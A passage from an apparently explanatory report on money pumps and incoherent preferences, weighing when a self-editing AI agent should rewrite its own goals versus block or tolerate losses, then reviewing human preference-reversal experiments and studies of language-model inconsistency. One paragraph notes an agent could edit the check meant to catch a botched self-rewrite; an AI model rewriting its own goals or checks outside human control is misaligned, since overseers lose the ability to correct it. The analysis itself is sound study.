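Moving halfway to the nearest coherent probabilities halves the sure loss and reduces the error however the judges vote. But becoming coherent doesn't always reduce the error. In the last row, the agent becomes coherent by changing only one probability, and its error is larger than before if judge 1 or judge 3 is alone.

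Dragonevskiy proves that an agent always reduces this kind of error by moving to the nearest probabilities that are coherent in groups of up to k claims, so it can benefit without becoming fully coherent. Other measures may not improve. When he adjusted a small language model's answers to make them coherent, without retraining it, its accuracy rose from 53 to 61 per cent on claims paired with their negations but fell from 50 to 47 per cent on pairs of paraphrases.

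Partial repair is less reliable for cyclic preferences, because they have no truth to get closer to. An agent that removes 99 of its 100 cycles can still lose all its money to a trader who knows about the last one. The repair helps mainly by making the remaining cycle harder to find, or by removing the cycles the agent was most likely to meet.

### How far self-repair could go

Omohundro addressed computing limits in 2012. He gave a formula for the fully rational action and noted that following it directly takes a number of steps proportional to

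N × S^N × A^N

for an agent that has S possible sensations and A possible actions at each of N moments. With ten of each and ten moments, that is 10²¹ steps, or about 30,000 years at a billion a second. He concluded that full rationality is too expensive in most environments, and that to understand real systems "we must therefore consider irrational systems".

Omohundro imagined a fully rational designer choosing, from a limited range of machines, the one that will produce the highest expected utility. With almost no computing power, the best machine may do the same thing all the time. This works perfectly for a creature on a line that only has to keep moving left to reach a reward. With a little more power, the machine can react to what it senses. With more still, it can learn, for example by trying two levers to see which gives the larger reward. More powerful machines build models of the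 world, reason about their own reasoning and eventually redesign themselves. Only a machine with enough computing power for the full formula becomes fully rational. Omohundro expected each increase in power to bring a smaller benefit than the last, so the designer should stop adding power when the benefit no longer justifies the resources required.

This prediction is more modest than the one in his earlier papers, although he still wrote that self-improving systems are drawn towards rational economic behaviour. A bounded agent would end up with the best design its resources allowed. Camara's result suggests that for many goals this design would violate the axioms, even if a perfectly rational designer had chosen it.

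The designer in Omohundro's account already has a utility function and uses it to compare the machines. An agent with cyclic preferences has no such function and has to repair itself with its own limited computing power. Finding the best design that its resources allow may also be a hard problem. Omohundro remarks that a designer can be simpler than what it designs, as evolution shows, but evolution worked over hundreds of millions of years without needing to produce the best possible animal.

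A bounded agent could realistically put the few hundred options it meets most often in a consistent order, dropping nearly as few preferences as possible. It could handle combinations of features with simple rules that have no circular dependencies, and keep its probabilities coherent within small groups of claims. Elsewhere it would rely on rules of thumb, some of them inconsistent. The remaining flaws would be hard for a trader to find too, but he could exploit the agent with just one, so the agent would have to find them all to prevent this.

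More computing power would let the agent check larger groups, but each increase in group size requires far more checks. With 1,000 claims, there are over 300 times as many groups of three as pairs, and about 250 times as many groups of four as groups of three.

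## When does repair pay better than blocking or tolerating the losses?

An agent with enough computing power to find a good repair might still do better to leave its preferences alone. Repair uses resources now and may go wrong, while the losses it prevents are in the future and may never happen. We can compare repair with blocking rules and with tolerating the losses by using a small illustrative model, which is original to this report and uses invented numbers.

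### The cost of each option

Divide the agent's future into periods, such as days. In each period, there is a probability q that someone or something exploits its flaw, and it then loses L. Both numbers depend on whom the agent trades with and how. A loss in the next period counts d times as much as the same loss now, where d is slightly less than 1. A cost of 1 unit in every period therefore adds up to

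1 + d + d² + … = 1/(1 − d)

If d is 0.999, this comes to 1,000 units.

An agent that tolerates its losses expects to lose qL per period, so

tolerating = qL/(1 − d)

A blocking rule costs b to set up. It makes the agent turn down some good trades, worth f per period, and it stops only a share s of the losses, so

blocking = b + (f + (1 − s)qL)/(1 − d)

To repair itself, the agent pays r to find its new preferences and install them. With probability p it botches the rewrite, which costs it M. Even after a successful rewrite, it will sometimes choose what the present agent likes less, and this costs v per period by its present preferences. So

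repair = r + pM + v/(1 − d)

Comparing these totals gives two conditions. Repair is cheaper than tolerating the losses if

qL > v + (1 − d)(r + pM)

and cheaper than blocking if

(1 − s)qL > v − f + (1 − d)(r + pM − b)

The left side of the second condition includes only the losses that the blocking rule fails to stop, so repair can save little when the rule works well. For an agent with gaps but no cycles in its preferences, Petersen's rule can stop every sure loss. When it does, s is 1 and the left side is zero. Repair is then better only if it costs less than the rule, however often traders approach the agent.

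### A worked example

Let L = 3, d = 0.999, b = 1, f = 0.02, s = 0.95, r = 20, p = 0.001, M = 50,000 and v = 0.005. Tolerating the losses then costs 3,000q, blocking costs 21 + 150q, and repair costs 75. The risk of a botched rewrite accounts for 50 of the 75.

| Chance of exploitation per period | Tolerating | Blocking | Repair | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 21 | 75 | Tolerating |
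| 5% | 150 | 28.5 | 75 | Blocking |
| 50% | 1,500 | 96 | 75 | Repair |

Tolerating the losses is cheapest when q is below about 0.007, blocking is cheapest from there to 0.36, and repair is cheapest above that. If a period is a day, traders would have to exploit the agent about 130 times a year before repair became the best choice. In the middle row, blocking is much cheaper than either alternative. Comparing only the other two would favor repair, which costs half as much as tolerating the losses.

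### The risk of a botched rewrite

Small changes in p make a large difference.

| Chance of a botched rewrite | Cost of repair | Repair is cheapest if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0.027 |
| 0.01% | 30 | 0.06 |
| 0.1% | 75 | 0.36 |
| 0.2% | 125 | 0.69 |
| 0.3% | 175 | Never |

In the last row, repair costs more than blocking even if a trader exploits the agent in every period.

The threshold for repair depends more on the risk of botching the rewrite than on the 20 units the agent uses to find and install its new preferences. If the repair used none of those units, the threshold would fall from 0.36 to 0.23. If it still used all 20 but the agent could not botch the rewrite, the threshold would fall to 0.027.

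In his *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), Omohundro gave good reasons to expect botched rewrites. He described about 30 lines of code that fifteen researchers and graduate students examined over six months before anyone noticed that a rare sequence of events could make it fail. He also mentioned the Ariane 5 rocket, worth $500 million, which blew up 40 seconds after take-off because of an error in converting a number from one format to another. He concluded that people should stop writing software and leave it to programs that can prove their code correct.

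Such proofs might well prevent slips in the code, but they show only that a program meets its specification. An agent with cyclic preferences has to specify which preference to drop, and if it chooses badly, the program will correctly implement the wrong preferences.

In the example, M is equivalent to losing 50 units every period and never correcting the mistake. If the agent restored a saved copy of itself after ten periods, M would be about 500, and repair would lose the least whenever q was above 0.03. But the agent might not restore the copy. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* points out that an agent may edit the part of itself that decides which later edits to accept. A botched rewrite could therefore damage the check that should have caught it, or leave the agent content with its new preferences. It would be safer to let an unmodified copy or a human decide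 when to restore the old version.

### Long horizons and many copies

Omohundro argued that self-improvement is extremely valuable to an AI because it makes every later action more effective. So a lasting repair should be worth more to an agent with a long future. In the model, this depends on whether a botched rewrite causes damage once or continually.

| d | Total cost of 1 unit per period | Repair is cheapest above this q, if a botched rewrite costs 50,000 in all | Repair is cheapest above this q, if it costs 50 per period |
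|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | Never | Never |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.25 |
| 0.99999 | 100,000 | 0.002 | 0.23 |

When d is 0.9999 and there is a single loss of 50,000, blocking never gives the smallest total loss. It gives up good trades worth 200 units over such a long future, while repair loses only 120 in total. But if the damage lasts as long as the agent does, the damage also grows with the horizon, and a very patient agent should still block most of the time.

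Patience also seems to make self-modification safer. The slightly careless agent that Tětek and colleagues describe could, by step 67, lose everything it still had to gain if each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. By the same formula, that would take about 900 steps with a factor of 0.99 and about 11,500 with a factor of 0.999.

Many copies of an AI could share the cost of a repair. If 1,000 copies have the same flaw, only one needs to look for the repair, so the search costs each copy almost nothing. Sharing the search lowers the threshold only to 0.23, as free self-editing did. But the copies can also test the rewrite on one copy first. If the test catches nine in ten botched rewrites, repair costs each copy about 10 units. That is less than blocking costs at any q, and less than tolerating the losses costs if q is above about 0.003.

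Copies also make blocking harder if they don't share their lists of refused options. If the rule then stops only half of the losses and the other numbers stay as in the original example, repair becomes cheapest at a q of 0.036, a tenth of the earlier threshold.

### Other uses for the same effort

The example's figure of 20 units for finding and installing a repair is right only if the agent has nothing better to do with its effort. Otherwise, the figure should reflect what that effort could have earned elsewhere, which Bales calls an opportunity cost. If the agent could earn 0.1 units per period by studying the stock market instead, the effort would be worth 100 units in all. Repair would then cost 155 units, and it would be the best choice only if q was above 0.89. Bales grants that an agent with enough effort available could make every improvement at once, but thinks we might doubt that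 any AI will reach that point.

Omohundro had a version of this idea. In the Stanford talk, he considered two programs that share a fixed amount of memory. If a little more memory would speed up one program more than the other, that program should get it, so the best division is the one at which both would gain equally from a little more. He called this the "Resource Balance Principle" and applied it to learning time, proving theorems, and the sizes of an animal's heart and lungs.

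Omohundro's principle should apply to flaws in preferences too. Suppose an agent has three preference cycles, and removing any of them would take 10 units of effort. Removing the first would save it 60 units, the second 12 and the third 1. If 10 units of effort put into the stock market would earn 15, the agent should repair only the first cycle. The principle therefore seems to imply that an agent would keep many minor flaws. That fits Omohundro's condition that repair must not take too many resources, but not his conclusion that self-improvement ends in an agent without any flaws.

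Removing the last few flaws may also take the most computation. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, gives the money pump as a reason to expect agents to behave like EU maximizers. But it calls the assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback, because the agent would have to compare an exponentially large number of possible futures. A cost of 20 units might be realistic for removing one cycle, but not for making the agent's preferences completely coherent.

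### Repairing before anyone attacks

Omohundro expected an AI to repair itself before any attack, whereas evolution removes only the weaknesses that competitors already exploit. At Stanford he added that this limit on evolution explains why people are quite rational in situations common in their evolutionary past and less rational in others.

But an AI could also wait for the first attack and repair itself afterwards. Let h be the chance that anyone ever exploits the flaw, X the amount that the first attack takes, and R the cost of repair. Repairing now costs R for certain, and waiting costs h(X + R) on average. (Discounting would make waiting look even better.) Early repair therefore pays only if

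X > R(1 − h)/h

If repair costs 75 units and the chance of an attack is 10 per cent, the first attack has to take more than 675 units, which is 225 times what a single pump takes in the example. If the chance is 50 per cent, the first attack has to take more than 75 units.

A rich agent might well lose that much in one attack. A trader who had prepared in private could run the pump thousands of times before the agent next checked its accounts. But a cap on spending would limit the damage, and at a 10 per cent chance of attack, a cap of 100 units would be enough to make waiting the better choice. By waiting, the agent would also learn which of its flaws traders had found, and wouldn't have to repair the others.

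Waiting doesn't work if the agent can't recognise an attack, for instance because its losses look like bad luck or are gains it missed. It also doesn't work if the attacker takes the resources the agent would need for the repair. Omohundro's case for acting early is much stronger for these flaws than for a cycle that wastes a little petrol.

### Weighing repair by expected value

These calculations multiply each loss by its probability and add the results, which is how an expected utility maximizer decides. The model therefore assumes that the agent already weighs its options the way Omohundro expected it to as a result of repair.

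The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four main challenges to the claim that all rational preferences fit expected utility theory: infinite value, goods that can't be compared, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion. Any of them could undermine the comparison. If a botched rewrite would be infinitely bad, no saving could justify even a tiny chance of it. If the agent can't compare a lost preference with lost money, it can't assign a number to v. If it knows only that p is between 0.01 and 1 per cent, repair may cost anywhere from 30 to 525 units.

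Some agents also distort probabilities, which departs from expected utility theory (l'Haridon and Vieider, 2019). An agent that treated a 0.1 per cent chance as 1 per cent would put the cost of repair at 525. It would rather block than repair, however often traders attacked it.

An agent that isn't yet an expected utility maximizer doesn't have to mind small losses either, as Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh pointed out. They compare it to people, who fall for extended warranties and marketing gimmicks but seldom let anyone exploit them repeatedly in the same obvious way.

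Small losses add up. If q is 0.1, the agent in the example loses 300 units, 3 at a time. An agent that always prefers more money to less has to regard this as a loss of 300, even if no single payment bothered it, but it may never add the payments together. *Risk Aversion or Myopia?* reports that people deciding whether to play a gamble many times consider how much they could lose on a single play, even when the overall prospects stay the same. Many who refused the repeated gamble accepted it once they saw the overall distribution of results. For example, a single even chance of winning £200 or losing £100 may look frightening, but someone who plays 100 times can expect to win £5,000 and has less than a one in 2,000 chance of losing money overall.

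So the reply works against an agent that ignores each loss only because it is small. Once such an agent sees the total, it has a reason to stop the losses, but it usually gives up less by blocking them than by repairing its preferences. When q is 0.1, it gives up 36 units by blocking and 75 by repairing.

Philosophers have debated a more general argument of this kind, about risk aversion. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory lets an agent give extra weight to bad outcomes. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that on common assumptions a rational agent is guided by its attitude to whole courses of action, and that Buchak's theory then implies roughly the same choices as expected utility theory. Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, rejects arguments that use the law of large numbers to reach a similar conclusion.

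Even if such arguments succeed, they cover only one side of the comparison. Over 10,000 periods with a 10 per cent chance of an attack in each, the agent will almost certainly suffer between 900 and 1,100 attacks. Without discounting, it will lose about 3,000 units, so a cautious agent and a bold one can agree on how much they would lose by tolerating the attacks. The risk of a botched rewrite carries an average loss of 50 units, but a botched rewrite happens at most once, so the agent will lose either 50,000 units or nothing.

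In a simple version of Buchak's theory, the agent starts from the worst outcome and adds the improvement that the better outcome would bring, multiplied by the square of its probability. Repair costs 50,025 units if the agent botches it and 25 if it doesn't, so the agent values repair at

−50,025 + 0.999² × 50,000 ≈ −125

It therefore treats repair as costing 125 units rather than 75, and prefers blocking until q reaches about 0.69. An agent that rewrote itself 1,000 times would face the risk often enough for averages to matter, but this would offer little reassurance, because with a 0.1 per cent risk each time it would have a 63 per cent chance of botching at least one rewrite.

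### Can the agent avoid the circle?

An agent might hope to solve the problem by examining its values before it decides. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves that under broad conditions an agent should expect to gain from doing this. Suppose the gardening AI with the hole in its fence for hedgehogs values a rewrite of its goals at 10 units. It expects that on reflection it would distinguish two ways of doing the rewrite, one worth 14 units and the other 6, though it doesn't yet know what they are. If it acts now, it is equally likely to get either, but if it reflects first, it can choose the one worth 14.

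Reflection takes effort, so London and Mohseni also work out when the AI should stop reflecting. If it expects to gain 4 units from the first round, 2 from the second and 1 from the third, and each round takes effort worth 1.5 units, it should stop after two rounds. If each round takes effort worth 5 units, it shouldn't start.

Their proof assumes an agent that already has utilities and probabilities. The agent's values become more precise, but it never has to give up a preference to make the rest consistent, so the theorem doesn't show whether an agent with cyclic preferences should repair itself. Another of their results covers agents that can't weigh their values against each other. Under a mild condition, there is some chance that a closer look will reveal an option that is better by every one of those values. An agent torn between saving money and keeping a preference might find a narrower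 repair that is better on both counts than no repair, and could choose it without calculating expected value.

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) developed a procedure for human subjects that doesn't require such a calculation either. They show people which of their choices conflict with the axioms and let them reconsider. An agent could compare two of its own conflicting choices and decide which one it would rather change.

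Deciding how long to think about all this raises the same difficulty. Omohundro considered an agent that thinks about what to do, then about how to think about it, and so on without end. He answered that at some point acting has a higher expected utility than further thought. This requires estimating expected utilities, so an agent that can't do that needs a cruder rule, such as never spending more than 1 per cent of what is at stake on deciding what to do.

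The circularity is less of a problem if the flaw affects only a small part of the agent's preferences. Omohundro's driver goes round the bay because of three preferences about cities, but he may be consistent about petrol, money and odds. If so, he can use those preferences to judge whether a repair is worth it. An agent that also mishandles probabilities can't rely on its calculations, even though it has more to repair.

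### Agreements to leave flaws alone

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh think the case for repair is strongest where agents compete, because someone is then likely to exploit a flaw. They add that a group of agents might agree to give up individual rationality for the sake of cohesion.

An agreement not to exploit one another's flaws would work mainly by lowering q. If it lowered q from 0.4 to 0.005, an agent that tolerated the losses would lose only 15 units, so it would have no reason to repair itself or even to set up a blocking rule. A trader who valued the agent's future business would have a reason to keep the agreement. If honest trade with the agent earned him 0.05 units per period, breaking the agreement would gain him at most 3 units from one pump and lose him 50 in future trade. He would be more tempted to break it if he could take a large sum at once or hide his identity.

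Other members of the group might also object to a repair. If they could not tell what an agent's new utility function left out, they might trade with it less. Suppose the agent lost 0.1 units per period as a result. It would then lose 175 units in total by repairing, more than it would lose by blocking even if someone exploited it in every period.

London and Mohseni argue that many conflicts look zero-sum only because both sides describe their options too coarsely. In their example, an arborist and a baker both want the same rare orange, until they find that one wants the seeds and the other the rind. Similarly, a trader who has found a flaw in an agent's preferences might prefer a single payment for reporting it to the trouble of running a money pump for years, and the agent might be glad to pay. The agent could then use the report to decide whether the flaw was worth repairing.

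## What do people do when an experimenter exploits their inconsistencies?

People often choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the bet they turned down. Psychologists call this inconsistency preference reversal, and since about 1970 experimenters have been able to use it to try money pumps on people.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer bet had a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points and otherwise lost 100. The riskier bet had an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points and otherwise lost 150. Each person chose between the bets and later named the lowest price they would accept for each one.

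In a version with imaginary money, 127 of 173 students put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. The opposite inconsistency, choosing the riskier bet but pricing the safer one higher, was rare. Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and lowering it to allow for the odds, but don't lower it enough. When they choose between two bets, they have no such starting point.

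Another 14 students played for real winnings. After a student named his price for a bet, the experimenter drew a random offer. If the offer was at least as high as his price, the student sold the bet for that offer. Otherwise he played it. A student who asked for more than the bet was worth to him could miss an offer he would have liked, so it was in his interest to name his true price. Even so, 11 of the 14 reversed at least once.

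In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding. They suspected that people had been careless because too little was at stake. But when people played for real money, 70 per cent of choices of the safer bet conflicted with the prices they put on the bets, compared with 56 per cent when people received a flat fee. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, points out that the people playing for money chose the safer bet less often, so these reversals made up a slightly smaller share of all their choices, 26 per cent compared with 29 per cent in the flat-fee group. Real money did not eliminate the inconsistency, but it is doubtful that money made it worse.

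In a preference reversal, someone chooses the safer of two bets but puts a higher price on the riskier one. This looks like a cycle. If she prices the riskier bet at $5 and the safer one at $3, she seems to like the riskier bet as much as $5, prefer $5 to $3, and like $3 as much as the safer bet, which she prefers to the riskier one. In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) tested whether people really had cyclic preferences by asking them to choose between each bet and a fixed sum of money. In 620 reversals, that sum lay between the person's two prices. The person's choices formed a cycle in only 10 per cent of these reversals. In almost two-thirds, the only discrepancy was that she had priced the riskier bet too high relative to her own choices. For example, she might price it at $5 but choose $4 over the bet.

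Most of these people could therefore have protected themselves by lowering one price, without giving up any preference they showed when choosing. Their inconsistency is easier to repair than that of Omohundro's driver, whose choices themselves are circular.

### A money pump in an interview

Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed the 11 students who had reversed and tried to persuade them to change their answers. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript of one interview, a student had chosen the safer bet above all three times, but priced it at 400 points and the riskier one at 550. Lichtenstein took him through these trades:

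| Trade | He gives | He receives | His points so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 550 points | The riskier bet | −550 |
| 2 | The riskier bet | The safer bet | −550 |
| 3 | The safer bet | 401 points | −149 |

He noticed that he was losing during the second trade, and agreed that Lichtenstein could repeat the cycle indefinitely. But he didn't want to change his answers. To be consistent, he would have had to price the riskier bet below 400 points, and he said he would not part with it for so little. He also would not have been happier playing it than playing the safer bet. Lichtenstein finally gave up, saying she had pushed him as far as she could "short of actually insulting you".

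Six of the 11 students changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so only after hearing about the money pump. The other two refused to change anything. No points changed hands in these trades, so those three students were responding to an argument rather than a loss.

### Losing real money

In most experiments on preference reversal, people have little to gain by being consistent. The economist Glenn Harrison estimated that an inconsistent decision in one of them cost the subject an average of 0.64 cents. Braga thinks the cost may have been several times higher, but that would still have been only a few cents.

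In a 1985 experiment that Braga describes, Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien made inconsistency much more expensive. Their subjects chose between the bets in six pairs, priced all 12 bets, and later repeated both tasks. One group was told that the experimenter might make any trade that fitted a subject's answers, but was not told about a money pump. If a subject preferred the safer bet but priced it at $3 and the riskier one at $5, the experimenter sold her the riskier bet for $5, swapped it for the safer one, and bought that back for $3. She lost $2 of her initial $7. The experimenter did this once for each pair in which her prices contradicted her choice. A second group did the same tasks without the pump.

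| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals per person, no pump | 1.89 | 1.68 |
| Reversals per person, pump | 2.42 | 1.60 |
| Average gap between the two prices, no pump | $4.79 | $3.41 |
| Average gap between the two prices, pump | $3.27 | $1.77 |

The exploited group cut its reversals by a third, but it had started with more of them and ended with almost as many as the other group. The effect on the money at risk is clearer. Multiplying the number of reversals by the average gap gives roughly what one round of pumping could take from each person. This amount fell from about $7.90 to $2.80 in the exploited group, and from about $9.10 to $5.70 in the other group.

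The smaller gaps suggest that people changed at least some of their prices, because changing only a choice would not shrink the gap. But the repair was far from complete, since the exploited subjects still reversed on more than a quarter of the pairs in the second run.

Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu made the lesson clearer in 1990. They showed 83 people three pairs of bets, one pair at a time, and asked which bet they preferred and what a fair price for each would be. The participants knew they would have to make any trade that fitted their answers. If the answers were inconsistent, the experimenters ran the money pump once for real money and asked about the same pair again, moving on to the next pair only when the answers were consistent.

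| | Reversed on pair 1 | Reversed on pair 2 | Reversed on pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 people who reversed on pair 1 | 29 | 5 | 0 |
| 11 people who first reversed on pair 2 | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| The other 43 people | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 29 | 16 | 7 |

The 29 people who reversed on the first pair needed an average of 1.7 rounds of losses to become consistent, and most of them remembered the lesson. Of the 40 people who had lost money on either of the first two pairs, only one reversed on the third. Six of the 43 who had lost nothing reversed on it, although they had seemed more consistent until then.

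We can't tell from these results how much anyone's preferences changed. Nobody in Chu and Chu's experiment played a bet, so the subjects had no need to care which bet was better. They could stop the losses by changing their choice, changing a price, or writing down any two prices in the right order.

Neither experiment let people protect themselves by refusing a trade, which is the simplest kind of blocking rule. A subject who noticed the money pump halfway through might have wanted to stop and keep the riskier bet, but she had agreed to trade according to her answers. People could defend themselves only by changing their answers.

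### Does the lesson carry over?

Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, tested whether people exploited in one setting would also become more consistent in another where nobody exploited them. *Valuing Pathogenic Risk*, by Shogren, Stamland and colleagues, describes the experiment. In each of 15 rounds, a computer gave each person two sets of bets to consider. After round 5, it began to run a money pump on one set, for real money. It never ran the pump on the other set, which offered real money to some people, imaginary money to others, and imaginary environmental experiences, such as a chance of seeing a grizzly bear, to a third group. A control group faced no pump on either set.

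People in the control group reversed about a third of the time and were no more consistent by the end. Among those who faced the pump on one set, reversals on the other set fell to about 20 per cent after 11 rounds and 10 per cent after 15. The effect was also strong when the money in the unexploited set was imaginary, but weaker for the environmental experiences.

People became consistent by lowering their prices for the riskier bets, without changing which bets they preferred when choosing. People's choices and prices usually conflict because they price the riskier bet too high, so lowering that price was the smallest repair available.

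The change might not have been a repair. The student in the interview would have been consistent if he had asked 399 points for the riskier bet, but he said that price would have been false. A subject could likewise follow a blocking rule of never pricing the bet she turned down above the one she chose, whatever she thought the bets were worth. Cherry and colleagues' subjects lowered their prices even where they had nothing to lose, which suggests they were doing more than defending themselves against one trader. But they were answering the same kind of question about both sets in the same session, so they may have just kept using the same rule.

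*Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) describes a later experiment in which Cherry and Shogren only explained money pumps, using imaginary examples. People became more consistent without losing anything. After real or imaginary pumping, people also put lower prices on other long-shot lotteries, even when they no longer had to choose between two bets. This isn't obviously a move towards coherence, because if someone's price for a lottery ticket conflicts with none of her other answers, lowering it removes no inconsistency.

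### Markets without a money pump

Loomes and colleagues argue that outside the laboratory, people rarely meet such an obvious money pump except in confidence tricks. They think people avoid these tricks mainly by following simple rules, such as ignoring strangers who make offers at the door or by email. These blocking rules work for people with all kinds of inconsistent preferences.

Ordinary trading might still make people more consistent by giving them practice and letting them see the results. James Cox and David Grether tested this in 1996 by auctioning the same bet five times in a row. In one version, five people each named a price for selling a bet. Whoever named the lowest price sold the bet at the second-lowest price, and the other four had to play it. After pricing both bets in a pair this way, people chose between them.

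Braga's figures for the subjects with real incentives cover 60 choices. When people chose the safer bet, as they did in 36 cases, their opening prices conflicted with that choice 27 times, but their final prices did so only 10 times. In the other 24 cases, people chose the riskier bet, and conflicts rose from 2 to 8. Trading therefore made people more consistent overall, but it made some people inconsistent who hadn't been before. Both changes would follow if people asked less and less for the riskier bet, whichever bet they preferred.

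They may have done so because they saw low market prices. The same three economists had raised this possibility in *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?* (2003) and called it shaping, meaning that people adjust what they think something is worth towards the price they have just seen. The 2007 paper describes an experiment with coffee mugs in which ten people took part in repeated auctions. Buyers' bids rose when the second-highest bid set the price, but fell when the ninth-highest bid did. If people had been discovering what a mug was really worth to them, it is hard to see why the auction rule should have affected whether their bids rose or fell.

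In a 2007 experiment that controlled for shaping, Loomes and colleagues found that repeated trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices but did not reduce preference reversal.

*Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones* (Braga, Humphrey and Starmer, 2009) reports two further experiments, in which people lowered their bids after bad results and showed little sign of following market prices. A moderate amount of trading removed the usual preference reversal, but people who went on trading developed the opposite one.

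A trader could exploit that too. Suppose someone prefers the riskier of two bets and at first prices it at $5 and the safer one at $3, which is consistent. After a few losses, she lowers her price for the riskier bet to $2 to avoid losing again, though she would still choose it over the safer one. The trader can now sell her the safer bet for $3, swap it for the riskier one, and buy that back for $2. This pump would not have worked at her original prices.

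### Why a self-editing agent might behave differently

Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to look for vulnerabilities that nobody had yet exploited. People in these experiments seldom did. Berg and colleagues warned their exploited group about possible trades, yet in the first run that group reversed more often than the other group. In Chu and Chu's experiment, 11 of the 54 people who were consistent on the first pair reversed on the second, although they knew the rules. People usually changed after someone had openly taken their money or explained how it could be done, and they changed the kind of answer that had made them exploitable. Nobody tested whether they had also dropped Allais preferences or filled gaps elsewhere in their preferences.

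An AI might be much better than the subjects at finding its flaws, because they could not search a complete record of their choices or read the procedure that produced their prices. Their failure to look ahead is therefore weak evidence against Omohundro's prediction.

The subjects' willingness to change is also weak evidence that an exploitable AI would repair its own preferences. They were revising prices they had made up minutes earlier, for bets they would probably never see again. Changing a price took no effort and could not damage anything else they cared about, and they could change it back in the next round. An AI that edited a lasting goal might have to live with the result. It could also often stop the losses by refusing a trade, which Berg's and Chu's subjects were not allowed to do.

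## How exploitable are language models, and do they correct themselves?

Experimenters can test a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, much as they test people. They can ask it thousands of questions and, with some models, read the exact probability of each answer. Most studies so far have examined whether a trader could exploit a model's answers, without anyone trading with it.

Inconsistent preferences and incoherent beliefs are separate faults, and a model can have either without the other.

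### Choosing between investments

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between two investments, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how widely the return may vary. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. To test transitivity, Buchanan and Foster checked whether a model that preferred one investment to a second, and the second to a third, also preferred the first to the third. Eleven models did so at least 95 per cent of the time, and four always did. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, 86 per cent.

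Many models favour an option because of its place in the list. These scores leave out that large inconsistency because Buchanan and Foster showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results before looking for cycles. When both option letters stood for the same investment, GPT-4o put about 99.5 per cent of its probability on one of them. This bias is harmless when the investments are identical, but it could decide a choice between two that the model rates almost equally.

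An irrelevant addition also changed the models' answers. Buchanan and Foster added a third investment that was worse than both of the others, and the models' strength of preference between the original two shifted. Gemma 4's average score corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15. If it had favoured X over Y by 3 to 1, it might favour X by 45 to 1 once the useless option was on the list, or favour Y by 5 to 1. For the smaller Llama 3.1 model, the factor was only about 1.2. (This is not a violation of the independence axiom, which concerns mixing lotteries.)

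A trader who wrote the offers might be able to exploit the position bias. If the model favoured whichever option came first, he could list Y first when it held X, and X first when it held Y, and charge a small fee for each swap. Buchanan and Foster didn't charge for swaps, so their results don't show how large a fee the model would accept. They also made the model pick a letter every time, so they could not have detected gaps in its preferences like those of the woman choosing between Leeds and Lisbon.

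### Inconsistency beyond noise

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether random slips could explain the inconsistencies. They repeatedly gave seven models every pair from each of four 50-item lists, using four wordings and both orders. For two lists, the models chose which joke was funnier or which person a runaway car should hit. For the other two, they chose which city had more people or which isotope had the longer half-life.

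Suppose a model has one fixed ranking and makes random slips. If it picks A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time, because A is further above C than B is. If it does so only 65 per cent of the time, the shortfall is 15 points. Chawla and colleagues averaged these shortfalls over all groups of three items. Some shortfall will appear by chance in any limited set of answers, so they simulated choosers with a single ranking to see how much to expect. The real models had larger shortfalls than the simulated choosers in nearly every combination of model and list, and in every combination when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time.

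In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

A shortfall need not involve a cycle like this one. The model that picks A over C only 65 per cent of the time still usually prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C. It would fail Chawla and colleagues' test but pass Buchanan and Foster's, which depends only on which option the model prefers, not how strongly. Two of the four lists ask about facts, so some of these inconsistencies are in beliefs rather than preferences, as when a model ranks city populations in a circle.

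Chawla and colleagues think a model may switch between several consistent rankings, much as the board of directors produced a cycle even though each of its three members was consistent. A mixture of rankings fitted to the answers often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. The effective number of rankings ranged from one to nearly five, depending on the model and the list.

### Rankings that appear only in the average

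In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two acts was morally worse. The acts involved seven kinds of wrong, such as disloyalty and physical harm, at six levels of severity. Each model made one set of choices for each severity level and order of presentation, which gave 12 sets per model and 60 in all.

| The choices fit | Sets out of 60 |
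|---|---|
| One ranking, followed at least half the time on every pair | 36 |
| One ranking, followed at least 90 per cent of the time on every pair | 8 |
| A mixture of rankings | 13 |

Reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one comparison, Grok's ranking of physical harm moved from the worst wrong to the second least bad.

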